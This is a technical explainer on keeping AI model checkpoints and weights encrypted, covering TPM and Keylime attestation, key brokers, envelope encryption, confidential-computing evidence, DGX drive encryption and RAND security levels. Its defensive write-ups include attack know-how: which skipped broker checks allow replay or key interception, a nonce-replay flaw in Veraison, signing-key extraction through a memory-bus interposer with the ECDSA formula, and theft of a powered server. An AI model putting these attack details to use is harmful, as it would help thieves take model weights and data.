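The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If K is 1011 and V is 0110, then U is 1101. Combining U and V the same way returns 1011, but neither share alone provides any information about K.

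The operator keeps U and gives V to the verifier, along with the acceptable PCR values. The release then works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the agent a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. The agent creates a temporary key pair. It resets PCR 16, which software is allowed to do, unlike with the boot PCRs, and extends it with a hash of the temporary public key.
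3. The TPM signs the nonce, PCR 16 and the requested PCRs with its attestation key. The agent sends this quote to the verifier with the temporary public key.
4. The verifier asks the registrar whether the attestation key is valid. It then checks the signature, the nonce, the hash in PCR 16 and the other PCR values.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts V with the temporary public key and sends it to the agent.
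6. The operator's tool sends its own nonce, checks the TPM's identity but not its boot state, and sends U in the same way.
7. The agent combines U and V to get K.

Someone who records the traffic gets only encrypted shares. An intruder on the verifier gets V for every server but cannot compute any K without U. Schear and colleagues compare the operator's share to a laptop password because it shows that a person meant to start this server.

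A server that restarts at night can't wait for that person, so after the first start the agent stores U in the TPM's non-volatile storage and discards K and V. At each later restart it needs only V, which the verifier sends after checking a new quote. This allows unattended restarts but makes the verifier more valuable to an attacker, because someone who controls it and can read U from a server now has both shares.

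In tests, providing a key this way took less than two seconds. A hardware TPM of the time could take half a second or more to make one signature, while the verifier could check up to 2,500 quotes a second.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, a 2019 study of rented physical servers, applied the method to disks. Once a server had passed attestation, the Keylime agent downloaded an encrypted archive containing the customer's kernel and initrd. The initrd held the keys for a LUKS-encrypted disk elsewhere on the network.

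### What each check prevents

Each of the broker's checks blocks a different attack.

| If the broker doesn't check | An attacker can |
|---|---|
| The signature on the quote | Send the approved PCR values from any computer |
| That the signing key is in a genuine TPM | Feed the approved measurements to a software TPM and sign the result |
| Which server the TPM belongs to | Use one approved machine to collect another machine's key |
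| The nonce | Send a quote recorded during an earlier, approved boot |
| The event log against the PCRs | Boot altered software and send the log of an approved boot |
| The measurements against an approved list | Boot any operating system and send an accurate quote |
| That the quote covers the temporary public key | Intercept a genuine quote, substitute their own public key and decrypt the reply |

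The last check is easy to overlook because everything else in the evidence is correct. *Key Release*, an online guide that ranks brokers by how strictly they check, uses it to separate its two highest levels. A broker that skips this check can confirm that the right software is running somewhere, but may send the key to someone else.

Two attackers still pass every check. One is a thief who resets a discrete TPM and replays approved measurements. Keylime's threat model excludes this attack because it rules out physical tampering with the processor, bus, memory or TPM. The other is an intruder with administrator rights on a correctly booted server, who can create a temporary key and request the disk key again. A broker can refuse the second attacker's request if it accepts only the value that PCR 11 has in the initrd.

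### A nonce that the verifier never compared

In June 2026, Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute in Estonia found that Project Veraison, an open-source verifier widely used as a model for such services, lacked one of these checks. Sokolov was testing it on signed records of AI agents' actions, but the flaw affects any use of its TPM evidence (Sokolov 2026, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*).

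Sokolov ran a software TPM, produced a quote over PCRs 1 to 4 and submitted it to Veraison. Veraison accepted the correct quote. It rejected one with a different value in PCR 4, and another in which Sokolov had changed one byte of the signed data. But it accepted an old quote sent in a new session, because it never compared the nonce inside the quote with the one it had just issued.

The omission was hard to notice because Veraison created a nonce for every session and copied it into its signed result, which made it look as if the check had used the nonce. Veraison leaves the nonce comparison to separate modules for each type of hardware. Sokolov read the code of five modules. The three for processor-based evidence, including AMD's, made the comparison, but the two for TPMs did not. Sokolov tested only one of the TPM modules. The test used a software TPM, but that doesn't weaken the finding,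 because the missing step is in the verifier.

The repair requires one line of code that makes the quote's nonce available and a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the identical quote in another. Sokolov reported the flaw on 28 June. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests but does not include the policy rule. A maintainer approved the change. Operators who use Veraison with TPMs should therefore add the rule and try replaying an old quote.

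The damage from a missing nonce check depends on how the broker protects the key it sends. Suppose someone records a quote from an approved boot, alters the server's initrd and returns the server. At the next start, the altered initrd sends the old quote. If the broker encrypts the disk key to the temporary key named in that quote, as Keylime does, the attacker can't read the reply, because the private half was lost from memory when the earlier boot ended. If the broker instead sends the disk key over any encrypted connection once the verifier approves, or encrypts it to a permanent key in the server's TPM, the altered initrd gets the disk key. Binding the reply to a temporary key limits the damage, but an operator should not depend on it.

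### A separate key for each checkpoint

A broker that releases a disk key opens the whole disk, however many checkpoints are on it. Envelope encryption divides the data more finely. Software encrypts each checkpoint under its own random data key, and the broker encrypts, or "wraps", that data key under a master key:

stored file = E(data key, checkpoint)

wrapped key = E(master key, data key)

The wrapped key can be stored next to the file, because nobody can unwrap it without the master key, which never leaves the broker. To open a checkpoint, a server sends the broker the wrapped key and its own attestation evidence. The broker checks the evidence, unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted to that server's temporary key.

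Suppose a storage system holds 200 one-terabyte checkpoints, and a server needs one of them to answer users' requests. The broker gives the server only that checkpoint's data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. An intruder on the server can read that checkpoint, but the other 199 stay encrypted as long as the broker's policy doesn't let the server request their keys too.

| | One volume key for a disk | One data key for each checkpoint |
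|---|---|---|
| What one release opens | Everything on the disk | One checkpoint |
| What the broker's log records | Which server unlocked its disk | Which server opened which checkpoint |
| A file copied to another system | Loses its encryption | Stays encrypted |
| Replacing the broker's master key | Rewrap one key per disk | Rewrap 200 short keys, about 6 kilobytes in all |
| Swap space, logs and temporary files | Encrypted | Not covered |

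The last row is a reason to use both methods, since programs can leave parts of a decrypted checkpoint in temporary files.

Rewrapping replaces the master key without re-encrypting the 200 terabytes of data. It doesn't help if someone has already copied a data key, in which case the owner has to re-encrypt that checkpoint under a new one. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that model weights are large enough to reach the limit on how much data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. It also warns that a thief can store encrypted weights for years in the hope that someone breaks the cipher or the key service.

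### Evidence from processors and GPUs

A TPM quote describes how a machine booted, but it does not stop the machine's administrator from reading the key out of memory later. This is a problem when a model's owner runs it on someone else's hardware. Confidential computing addresses this by running software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which on current server processors is usually a confidential virtual machine with encrypted memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

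The processor measures the virtual machine when it starts and signs a report of the result. Software inside the virtual machine can put a nonce and the hash of a temporary public key in one field of the report. This field serves the same purpose as the nonce and PCR 16 in a TPM quote.

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) combines the two kinds of evidence by placing a software TPM in the protected memory of an AMD virtual machine and storing AMD's signed report where the endorsement certificate would normally be. The processor's report authenticates the software TPM, which then signs quotes in the usual way. The only change needed in Keylime was to the function that checks whether a TPM is genuine. The main version of Keylime has no specific support for TEEs. Keylime's documentation also warns that a hostile host could clone a virtual machine along with its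 TPM, so a verifier has to tie each quote to one running copy.

Trustee is a broker built for this kind of evidence. It is part of Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside protected virtual machines. According to Trustee's *Architecture*, the Key Broker Service receives requests, the Attestation Service checks the evidence, and a third service supplies the approved measurements, called reference values.

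Trustee applies two policies before it releases a secret. An attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values and rates the machine's state. A resource policy then determines whether a machine with that rating may have the secret it requested. This separation lets an operator change which machines may open a checkpoint without rewriting the rules for each processor. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee by default refuses any request without valid TEE evidence.

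A server that runs a large model also needs evidence from its GPUs, because the decrypted weights end up in their memory. An attacker might pair a good report from the processor with a GPU report from another computer. To prevent this, software in the virtual machine collects the GPU evidence first and puts its hash in the processor's report:

report field = H(GPU evidence, with the session's other data)

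The processor then signs the field along with everything else. If anyone removes or swaps the GPU evidence on the way, the hash no longer matches.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run a model on their own hardware without being able to copy it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for a virtual machine:

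1. The model's provider builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the model and writes the policy for releasing its key.
2. The platform operator, who owns the hardware, sets up the firmware and GPUs and starts the image.
3. The verifier issues a fresh nonce. The virtual machine returns evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
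5. The key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's decision, then sends the model key into the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

*Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is also the title of a version for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. That version assigns these steps to Trustee's key broker and to two agents inside the virtual machine. In both versions, the operator can switch the server off or refuse to start it, but should never see the key.

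NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says a system must "fail closed", meaning it withholds the key if the evidence, reference values or policy do not match. It must also keep an audit record of every release, without writing keys, weights or users' prompts into the record.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for this architecture excludes flaws in the software that runs the model, side channels (leaks through timing, power use or similar effects), physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. The last exclusion is important because a compromised administrator could approve an image that copies the weights, and every step above would still work as designed.

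### Where to run the broker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar way to release a key. An enclave, their word for the protected program, sends the key service a wrapped data key and an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service checks the document and returns the data key encrypted to that public key. The paper describes how such a system should work, and Anthropic has not said that it runs one. The paper's most useful part gives three options for who should operate the key service.

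| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud provider's own key service | It can already check the provider's enclaves | Someone with the right account, or the provider itself, can change the policy |
| On a machine that the model's owner controls | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The owner has to build a secure service and check evidence correctly |
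| Inside the TEE with the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have nowhere to store a key between restarts |

AWS KMS, Amazon's cloud key service, can check the measurements of a Nitro enclave, Amazon's isolated virtual machine, before it releases a key. This option requires the least work from the customer, who does not have to run a verifier or collect certificates from a processor manufacturer. But the customer can't inspect the code that decides whether to release the key, so *Key Release* ranks AWS KMS below Trustee. It ranks the equivalent services from Microsoft and Google level with Amazon's.

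That ranking measures independence from the provider, not reliability. A company that runs its own broker can make mistakes that Amazon's engineers would probably have caught, and even Veraison's developers, who specialise in attestation, shipped two modules that ignored the nonce. The cloud service may well be the safer choice for an operator that already trusts Amazon with its servers, but it isn't suitable for one that considers the provider a possible attacker.

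With a cloud service, the more likely danger is that an attacker takes over the customer's own account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a customer's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, then edits the key's policy to allow their own requests, without having to forge any evidence. Permission to edit the policy is therefore equivalent to permission to decrypt the model, and an operator should restrict it just as tightly.

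The strictest option keeps the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a RAND study of model security effectively requires this option for models that need protection from the most capable state attackers.

### When the broker is wrong, offline or too late

An attacker who can add one entry to the reference values can approve an altered initrd for the whole fleet. If each server stored its own TPM policy, the attacker would have to change every server. The operator should therefore protect the reference values at least as well as the keys, for example by requiring two people to approve each change.

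Old entries are dangerous too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired enclave with a known flaw, lets it obtain the key and then exploits the flaw. The broker can prevent this once the operator remembers to remove the enclave's measurements.

Missing entries make healthy machines fail the check. *PRA-TLS* cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made Keylime report healthy machines as untrustworthy. If a broker used the same outdated list, those machines would not unlock at their next restart. The operator has to add the new measurements before installing an update and remove the old ones after the last server has restarted.

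If the broker goes down, running servers keep working because they already have their keys, but none can restart. The problem is that a power cut that stops the servers may also stop the broker. The broker's own disk also needs a key, which it can't get from itself, so someone may have to start the first broker by hand, or a hardware security module may have to hold its key. Capacity is unlikely to be a problem, since at the rate Keylime achieved in 2016, a verifier could check quotes from 2,000 servers in less than a second.

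The broker may also depend on other companies. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that Trustee can pass evidence to verification services run by NVIDIA or Intel. An outage at a service the broker relies on could then prevent the operator from restarting systems in its own building. A second broker at another site helps with local failures, but it also creates another copy of the keys for attackers to target.

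Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a server needs the weights. This gives an attacker less time to send requests to the service. If a person has to make the connection, however, the server can no longer restart unattended.

Revoking a server's access blocks only its future requests. Keylime keeps requesting quotes after the server has started, and it can use Linux's record of the files that programs open. In the 2016 tests, it detected a forbidden change in as little as 110 milliseconds and could then have the server's network certificates revoked. But by then the disk key is already in the kernel's memory, and an intruder may have copied it. Cutting the server's power removes the key from its memory but leaves any copy the intruder made. If the intruder also copied the encrypted data, re-encrypting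 the original doesn't protect the stolen data.

### Extracting the keys that sign the evidence

All of these brokers rely on the assumption that only a genuine processor can sign a genuine report. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed how to extract the signing key from an Intel server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the attack.

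Researchers built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment record the traffic. Their setup used second-hand parts and simple soldering and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The processor encrypts the traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt a value directly, but can tell when it appears again at that address.

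This is enough to recover a signing key. To make a signature, the processor picks a secret number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the software calculates a table of multiples of the point, then works through *k* in short pieces and reads the table entry each piece selects. With pieces of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 reads. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and compared the later reads against them. Each match revealed one piece of *k*.

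Anyone who knows *k* for one signature can calculate the private key *d*. In the standard signature method, ECDSA, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and *h* is the hash of the signed message:

s = (h + r·d) / k

and therefore

d = (s·k − h) / r

With h = 5, r = 3, s = 18 and k = 4, d = (72 − 5) / 3 modulo 23. Since 67 leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23, d = 21 / 3 = 7.

The researchers extracted the key that gives Intel's attestation its authority from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, without any protected memory. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer. Putting a hash of the GPU evidence in the processor's report would not have prevented this, because an attacker who can sign the report can put any hash in it.

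On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), by other researchers, describes a software attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that recovers the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, another 2026 attack on AMD servers, in which a malicious host can forge attestation reports and read protected memory. Neither attack requires physical access.

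TEE.fail followed two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. According to SecurityWeek, both companies responded to the two earlier attacks in the same way. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks in general.

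These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave a gap for anyone worried about a stolen or altered server. The gap will probably last, since Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and the server version had to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

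In the meantime, a broker can limit what an attacker can do with an extracted signing key. Chuang and colleagues recommend that it accept only a list of processors known to be in secure places, instead of any genuine processor with approved software. If someone steals a server, the operator removes its processor from the list, and the broker then rejects reports signed with its key. This doesn't help if the attacker extracts the key and returns the server before anyone notices. The attacker can then use another computer to request that server's keys for as long as its processor stays on the list.

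## Encrypted checkpoints on GPU servers in 2026: theft and tampering

A training cluster usually holds several copies of the same checkpoint, often encrypted with different keys. A TPM policy or key broker protects only the copies whose keys it controls.

### Where the copies are

Training software saves checkpoints at intervals, often to fast solid-state (NVMe) drives inside the GPU servers before copying them to the cluster's shared storage. Older checkpoints may move to backups or to object storage, a service that lets programs fetch files by name over the network.

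| Copy | Key that usually protects it | Does sealing the GPU server's disk key protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| NVMe drives in the GPU server | The server's LUKS2 volume keys, or keys inside the drives | Yes, if the data drives depend on the sealed key too |
| Shared file system | Keys on the storage servers | No, but it can protect the credentials for reaching the files |
| Object storage | A key in the storage provider's key service | No, but it can protect the credentials for reaching the files |
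| Backups | The backup system's key | No |

A shared file system decrypts files for any machine it accepts as a client. A thief who gets a credential from one GPU server and can reach the storage network can read every checkpoint that the credential covers, even if the operator sealed the server's boot disk. Some file systems accept clients by network address alone, so anyone who connects a machine at the right address can read the files.

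Keeping the credential on the encrypted boot disk protects it from someone who steals only that disk. For stronger protection, a key broker can check the server's boot state before issuing a credential that expires after, say, an hour, so a stolen credential would soon stop working.

The operator can also encrypt each checkpoint file under its own data key, as in envelope encryption, so the file stays encrypted on shared storage, in object storage and in backups. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with the company Tinfoil on putting model weights in encrypted containers and loading them in attested enclaves. If the software decrypts a file before caching it on a local drive, that drive still needs its own encryption.

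### NVIDIA's tool for DGX data drives

DGX is NVIDIA's own line of GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives*, the data drives in recent models generally form a RAID 0 array, which spreads data across all the drives for speed. Administrators must stop cachefilesd, a Linux service that keeps local copies of network files, before erasing the array. Parts of a checkpoint may therefore be on these drives even if nobody deliberately put them there.

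NVIDIA provides a tool called nv-disk-encrypt for models from the DGX-2 to the DGX B300. It works only if all the data drives are self-encrypting, and it does not manage the operating system's drive, even if that drive can encrypt itself. The tool works as follows:

1. The administrator chooses a password for each data drive or has the tool generate random ones.
2. The tool stores these passwords in a vault, which has its own password.
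3. The administrator turns on locking. From then on, the drives lock whenever they lose power.
4. At the next start, the server mounts its root file system and then unlocks the data drives automatically.

The vault is normally on the server's file system. If the administrator enables the TPM, the tool stores the vault and the drive passwords in the TPM instead. NVIDIA prefers this because both then survive if the operating system is reinstalled, but NVIDIA's *Installing the Software* lists the TPM software as optional.

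NVIDIA's manual does not mention PCRs, and two details suggest that the tool does not use them. Reinstalling the operating system often changes the measurements of the boot loader and kernel, yet NVIDIA presents the TPM as a way to keep the vault through a reinstallation. NVIDIA also says that access to the TPM's contents depends on a password, and that an owner who loses the password has to clear the TPM. By contrast, NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches lists what goes into PCRs 0, 4 and 7.

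This isn't proof, because a policy covering only the firmware's PCRs could also survive a reinstallation. An operator can find out by changing the kernel on a test server, then separately turning off Secure Boot, and checking after each change whether the data drives still unlock. Until someone has done this, it is safest to assume that the tool does not bind the keys to PCR values.

Under that assumption, a thief who takes only a data drive gets ciphertext. A thief who also takes the operating system's drive may be able to read the data, because if the vault is a file, it is on that drive, probably along with whatever the server uses to open it unattended. Storing the vault in the TPM prevents this because the TPM stays in the server.

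Neither location protects against the theft of a whole server whose operating system drive is unencrypted. The thief can connect that drive to another computer, add an administrator account, put the drive back and switch the server on. The data drives then unlock, and the thief logs in. Someone with access to the rack could instead leave the server in place and add a program that sends out checkpoints. Binding the keys to PCRs would not necessarily prevent either attack, because the usual PCRs do not cover accounts or programs on the root file system.

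Encrypting the operating system's drive with LUKS2 prevents both changes. If the vault is a file on that drive, unlocking the data drives also depends on whatever protects the operating system's drive, such as a Tang server or a broker. The TPM is probably a worse place for the vault in this arrangement, although NVIDIA prefers it, because a thief could start a different operating system and try to read the vault directly from the TPM, where only a password would protect it.

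The drives lock only when they lose power, so the data drives may still be unlocked if an attacker restarts a running server without cutting the power and boots a different operating system from a USB stick.

### One server, four ways to unlock it

Suppose a GPU server has a one-terabyte checkpoint cached on its data drives. LUKS2 encrypts all the server's disks, and the key for the data drives is a file on the root disk, so anyone who unlocks the root disk can read the checkpoint.

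The server starts from a unified kernel image, and its initrd offers no shell. The TPM policy covers Secure Boot and accepts only the value PCR 11 has while the initrd is running. The broker applies the same rule. Tang and the broker are reachable only from the operator's network. The attacker has no recovery key and does not attack the TPM's hardware.

The table shows whether the attacker can read the checkpoint, and why.

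| Attack | TPM-only unlock | Tang alone | TPM plus Tang | Key broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives removed and taken away | No: the TPM is still in the server | No: Tang is out of reach | No: both are missing | No: another machine can't prove that it is this server |
| Server stolen while off and started elsewhere | Possibly: the disk unlocks, but the thief must get past the login prompt | No: Tang is out of reach | No: Tang is out of reach | No: the broker is out of reach, or the owner has revoked the server |
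| Initrd altered and server returned | No: PCR 11 has changed | Yes: Tang does not check software | No: the TPM withholds its share | No: the new measurement is not on the approved list |
| Root disk swapped for the attacker's | No: PCR 11 changes before the attacker's software runs | Yes: Tang answers the attacker's software | No: the TPM withholds its share | No: the broker refuses requests after the initrd |
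| Intruder with root on the running server | Yes: the disk is open | Yes: the disk is open | Yes: the disk is open | Yes: the disk is open |

Several of these answers depend on details that are easy to get wrong. For example, if the TPM policy and broker also accept PCR 11 values from later in the boot, software on the swapped disk can request the key again. Every answer in that row then becomes "Yes", unless the initrd rejects the disk.

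An attacker who resets a discrete TPM and replays approved measurements while the server is still in the rack can read the checkpoint under any of the four methods. A thief who does this elsewhere can defeat TPM-only unlock but still can't reach Tang or the broker.

Swapping a data drive does not expose the cached checkpoint, but the server might write its next checkpoint where the attacker can read it, as with a forged LUKS2 header.

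None of the methods slows the intruder described in the last row. Copying one terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. But using a separate key for each checkpoint limits what the intruder can open.

A cache may not need a stored key. Linux can encrypt a drive under a random key that it generates at each start and never saves. When the server loses power, the cached data becomes unreadable to everyone, including the owner, and the server downloads the checkpoint again after it restarts. The operator has no cache key to seal, back up or revoke, but still has to protect the credentials for shared storage.

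The drawback is the extra network traffic. If 2,000 servers each download one terabyte after a power cut, the storage system has to send 2,000 terabytes, which takes about 33 minutes even at one terabyte per second. This approach is probably worthwhile for data that is also stored elsewhere, but it is unsuitable for a new checkpoint that the server has not yet copied to shared storage.

### Recovery keys

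Recovery keys bypass the TPM, Tang and the broker, so an operator should not keep them on storage the GPU servers can read, or on a system that needs one of those keys to start.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, recommends requiring two people to authorise sensitive operations on models and their keys. One way to enforce this is to split a secret so that neither person can use it alone. Splitting would also suit recovery keys.

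With Tang, an operator can recover a disk without keeping a permanent recovery key. Red Hat describes a procedure for a server that has lost its connection to Tang:

1. A technician at the server copies the Clevis data from the disk's header and sends it to a colleague who has access to Tang.
2. The colleague uses Tang to recover the passphrase and sends it back securely.
3. The technician types the passphrase, and the server starts.
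4. Once the connection returns, the technician replaces the keys.

Red Hat says the technician should not have remote access to Tang's network. If the disk also requires a TPM, recovery is more complicated because the colleague can recover only one of the two shares. Bringing a copy of Tang's private keys to the server would also work, but Red Hat treats this as a breach. The operator then has to replace the keys and re-encrypt every server.

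Self-encrypting drives have no equivalent procedure. If the owner of a DGX server loses a drive's password, they can reuse the drive only after a factory reset, which requires the code printed on the drive's label and destroys the data. In a RAID 0 array, losing one drive's password makes the data on every drive in the array unusable.

NVIDIA therefore recommends backing up the passwords, which the tool can export to a file in a temporary directory. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the DGX A100 Self-Encrypting Drives*, this file lists each drive's serial number with its password, so the administrator should copy it somewhere safe and delete the original. The A100 manual also tells administrators to delete any password file they wrote for the initial set-up, a step that the manual for newer models leaves out.

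### After a server is stolen

Data centre thefts do happen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a 2007 news report about masked thieves who stormed a Chicago data centre that had been raided before.

If a server was off when it was stolen, the owner should first revoke its credentials for shared storage. A credential for object storage may work from anywhere on the internet and give access to far more checkpoints than were on the server. The owner can then delete the server's entry from the broker, if it used one. With TPM-only unlock, the owner can revoke only the storage credentials.

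Red Hat does not consider the loss of a server that uses Tang a disaster, but still suggests replacing Tang's keys in case the thieves later gain access to Tang. An automated system can rebind the remaining servers to the new keys in the background.

A server stolen while it is running is a harder problem because its disks are already unlocked. Red Hat mentions an extreme recovery method for a server that can't reach Tang. Staff connect the server to a battery, take it somewhere with access to Tang, let it unlock its disks and bring it back without switching it off. A thief could also use a battery to take an unlocked server out of a building. If the server has two power supplies, the thief may be able to switch them to the battery one at a time.

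Every method in the table fails in this case. Revoking the server's access does not help, because the server does not need the key again until it restarts. The thief still has to get into the running system, but can keep trying as long as the server has power.

GPU servers are heavy and use a lot of power, which makes this theft difficult but not impossible. An operator could configure each server to shut down if someone opens its case or if it loses contact with the cluster for several minutes. With the second rule, a network fault would also shut down every server, so the rule suits a small group of servers with especially valuable checkpoints better than a whole fleet.

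### Restarting after a power cut

After a site-wide power cut, the key servers have to start before the GPU servers, but the key servers' own disks may be encrypted. If they get their disk keys from a service on the GPU cluster, or from each other, neither group of servers can start.

Red Hat advises against running Tang on the same cluster that it unlocks. It recommends redundant power and network connections to the Tang servers, and suggests that requiring a person to start them can be worthwhile because their keys are so sensitive. Applied to a whole site, that advice leads to an order like this:

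1. Staff start the network equipment, along with any name and time services that the key servers need.
2. Two people unlock the first key server with a passphrase or a hardware token.
3. The other key servers unlock with help from the first.
4. The storage servers start, followed by the GPU servers.

Only the second step requires someone to unlock a disk. GPU servers that use Tang keep trying to reach it until it responds, then unlock automatically. Two sites can also unlock each other's key servers after a power cut at either site. If both lose power at once, someone still has to unlock one of the key servers by hand.

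If Tang starts and finds no keys in the expected place, by default it creates new ones and begins serving them. This could happen after a power cut if the encrypted volume with the real keys is not open yet. The existing GPU servers would stay locked, and any server enrolled in the meantime would depend on the new keys. An operator can avoid this by making Tang stop and wait for a person if its keys are missing.

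A full restart is worth rehearsing because restarting a single server checks only that server's policy. To find a circular dependency, an operator has to trace what each service needs to start, or switch everything off and start it again.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, revised in June 2024, sets out five security levels, each with the measures needed to defend against a more capable attacker than the last. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, adapts the same framework to protect research methods.

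| Level | Attackers it should stop | Storage and keys | Checks on machines and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most trivial | Encryption of at least 128 bits, on a best-effort basis | Modern devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| 2 | Most professional opportunists | At least 256 bits; weights only on servers; keys in a key management system | Monitoring of critical security settings |
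| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, on dedicated machines | Frequent comparison of security software with a trusted copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Weights encrypted under a key that exists only inside a TEE | Only audited, signed code in the TEE; automatic checks before a device joins the network |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in special hardware; no way to recover a lost key | Formal verification of critical hardware |

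None of the levels explicitly requires a server to prove what it booted before it gets a disk key. Level 2 requires authentication to use a decryption key, but an operator could arguably meet that requirement with a TPM that unlocks the disk for anyone who switches on the server. A key broker would meet it more convincingly, because it can withhold the key from an altered or stolen server.

Level 3's limit on copies matters just as much for a training cluster. If 2,000 GPU servers each cache a checkpoint, the operator has 2,000 more copies to protect. RAND's rule that employees can't freely make copies should apply to automatic caches too.

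The ban on key recovery at level 5 conflicts with the usual advice to keep a recovery key. This doesn't matter for a cache, which a server can download again. Losing the only key to the main copy would mean losing the model, so an owner would need at least two copies under separate keys. RAND accepts this kind of risk at level 5, where it puts security well ahead of availability.

RAND relies on limiting outbound data to protect against an intruder on a running server. One of its examples is a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 285 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could still be useful to a thief, and recommends planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. Copying a checkpoint one-tenth the size would still take more than 28 years.

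RAND also has an online guide with shorter recommendations. *Deploy* advises encrypting weights at rest with hardware-based encryption, backing them up securely and verifying their integrity with hashes or signatures. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* is less useful here because it does not explain how to make a key depend on boot state, and it defines attestation broadly enough to include assurances about a model's fairness and performance. It also repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which *TEE.fail* has since shown to be wrong for current server processors.

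### What AI laboratories have published

No leading AI laboratory appears to have published how it unlocks the disks that hold its checkpoints. The design principles from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic cover key release for running a model, not the storage of checkpoints during training. Irregular describes confidential computing as an emerging way to secure model weights.

The draft SL5 standard comes closer to an industry position. It builds on RAND's level 5, and its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

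Under their design, an intruder with root on a running server would find only ciphertext on the disk and in the host's memory. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU or other AI accelerator, which would keep its keys in a secure component that the host can't access. The accelerator would measure its own firmware at startup and prove the result before anyone sent it sensitive data.

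Current accelerators do not fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a TEE in the host's processor. They advise laboratories to work with manufacturers while the next accelerators are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop.
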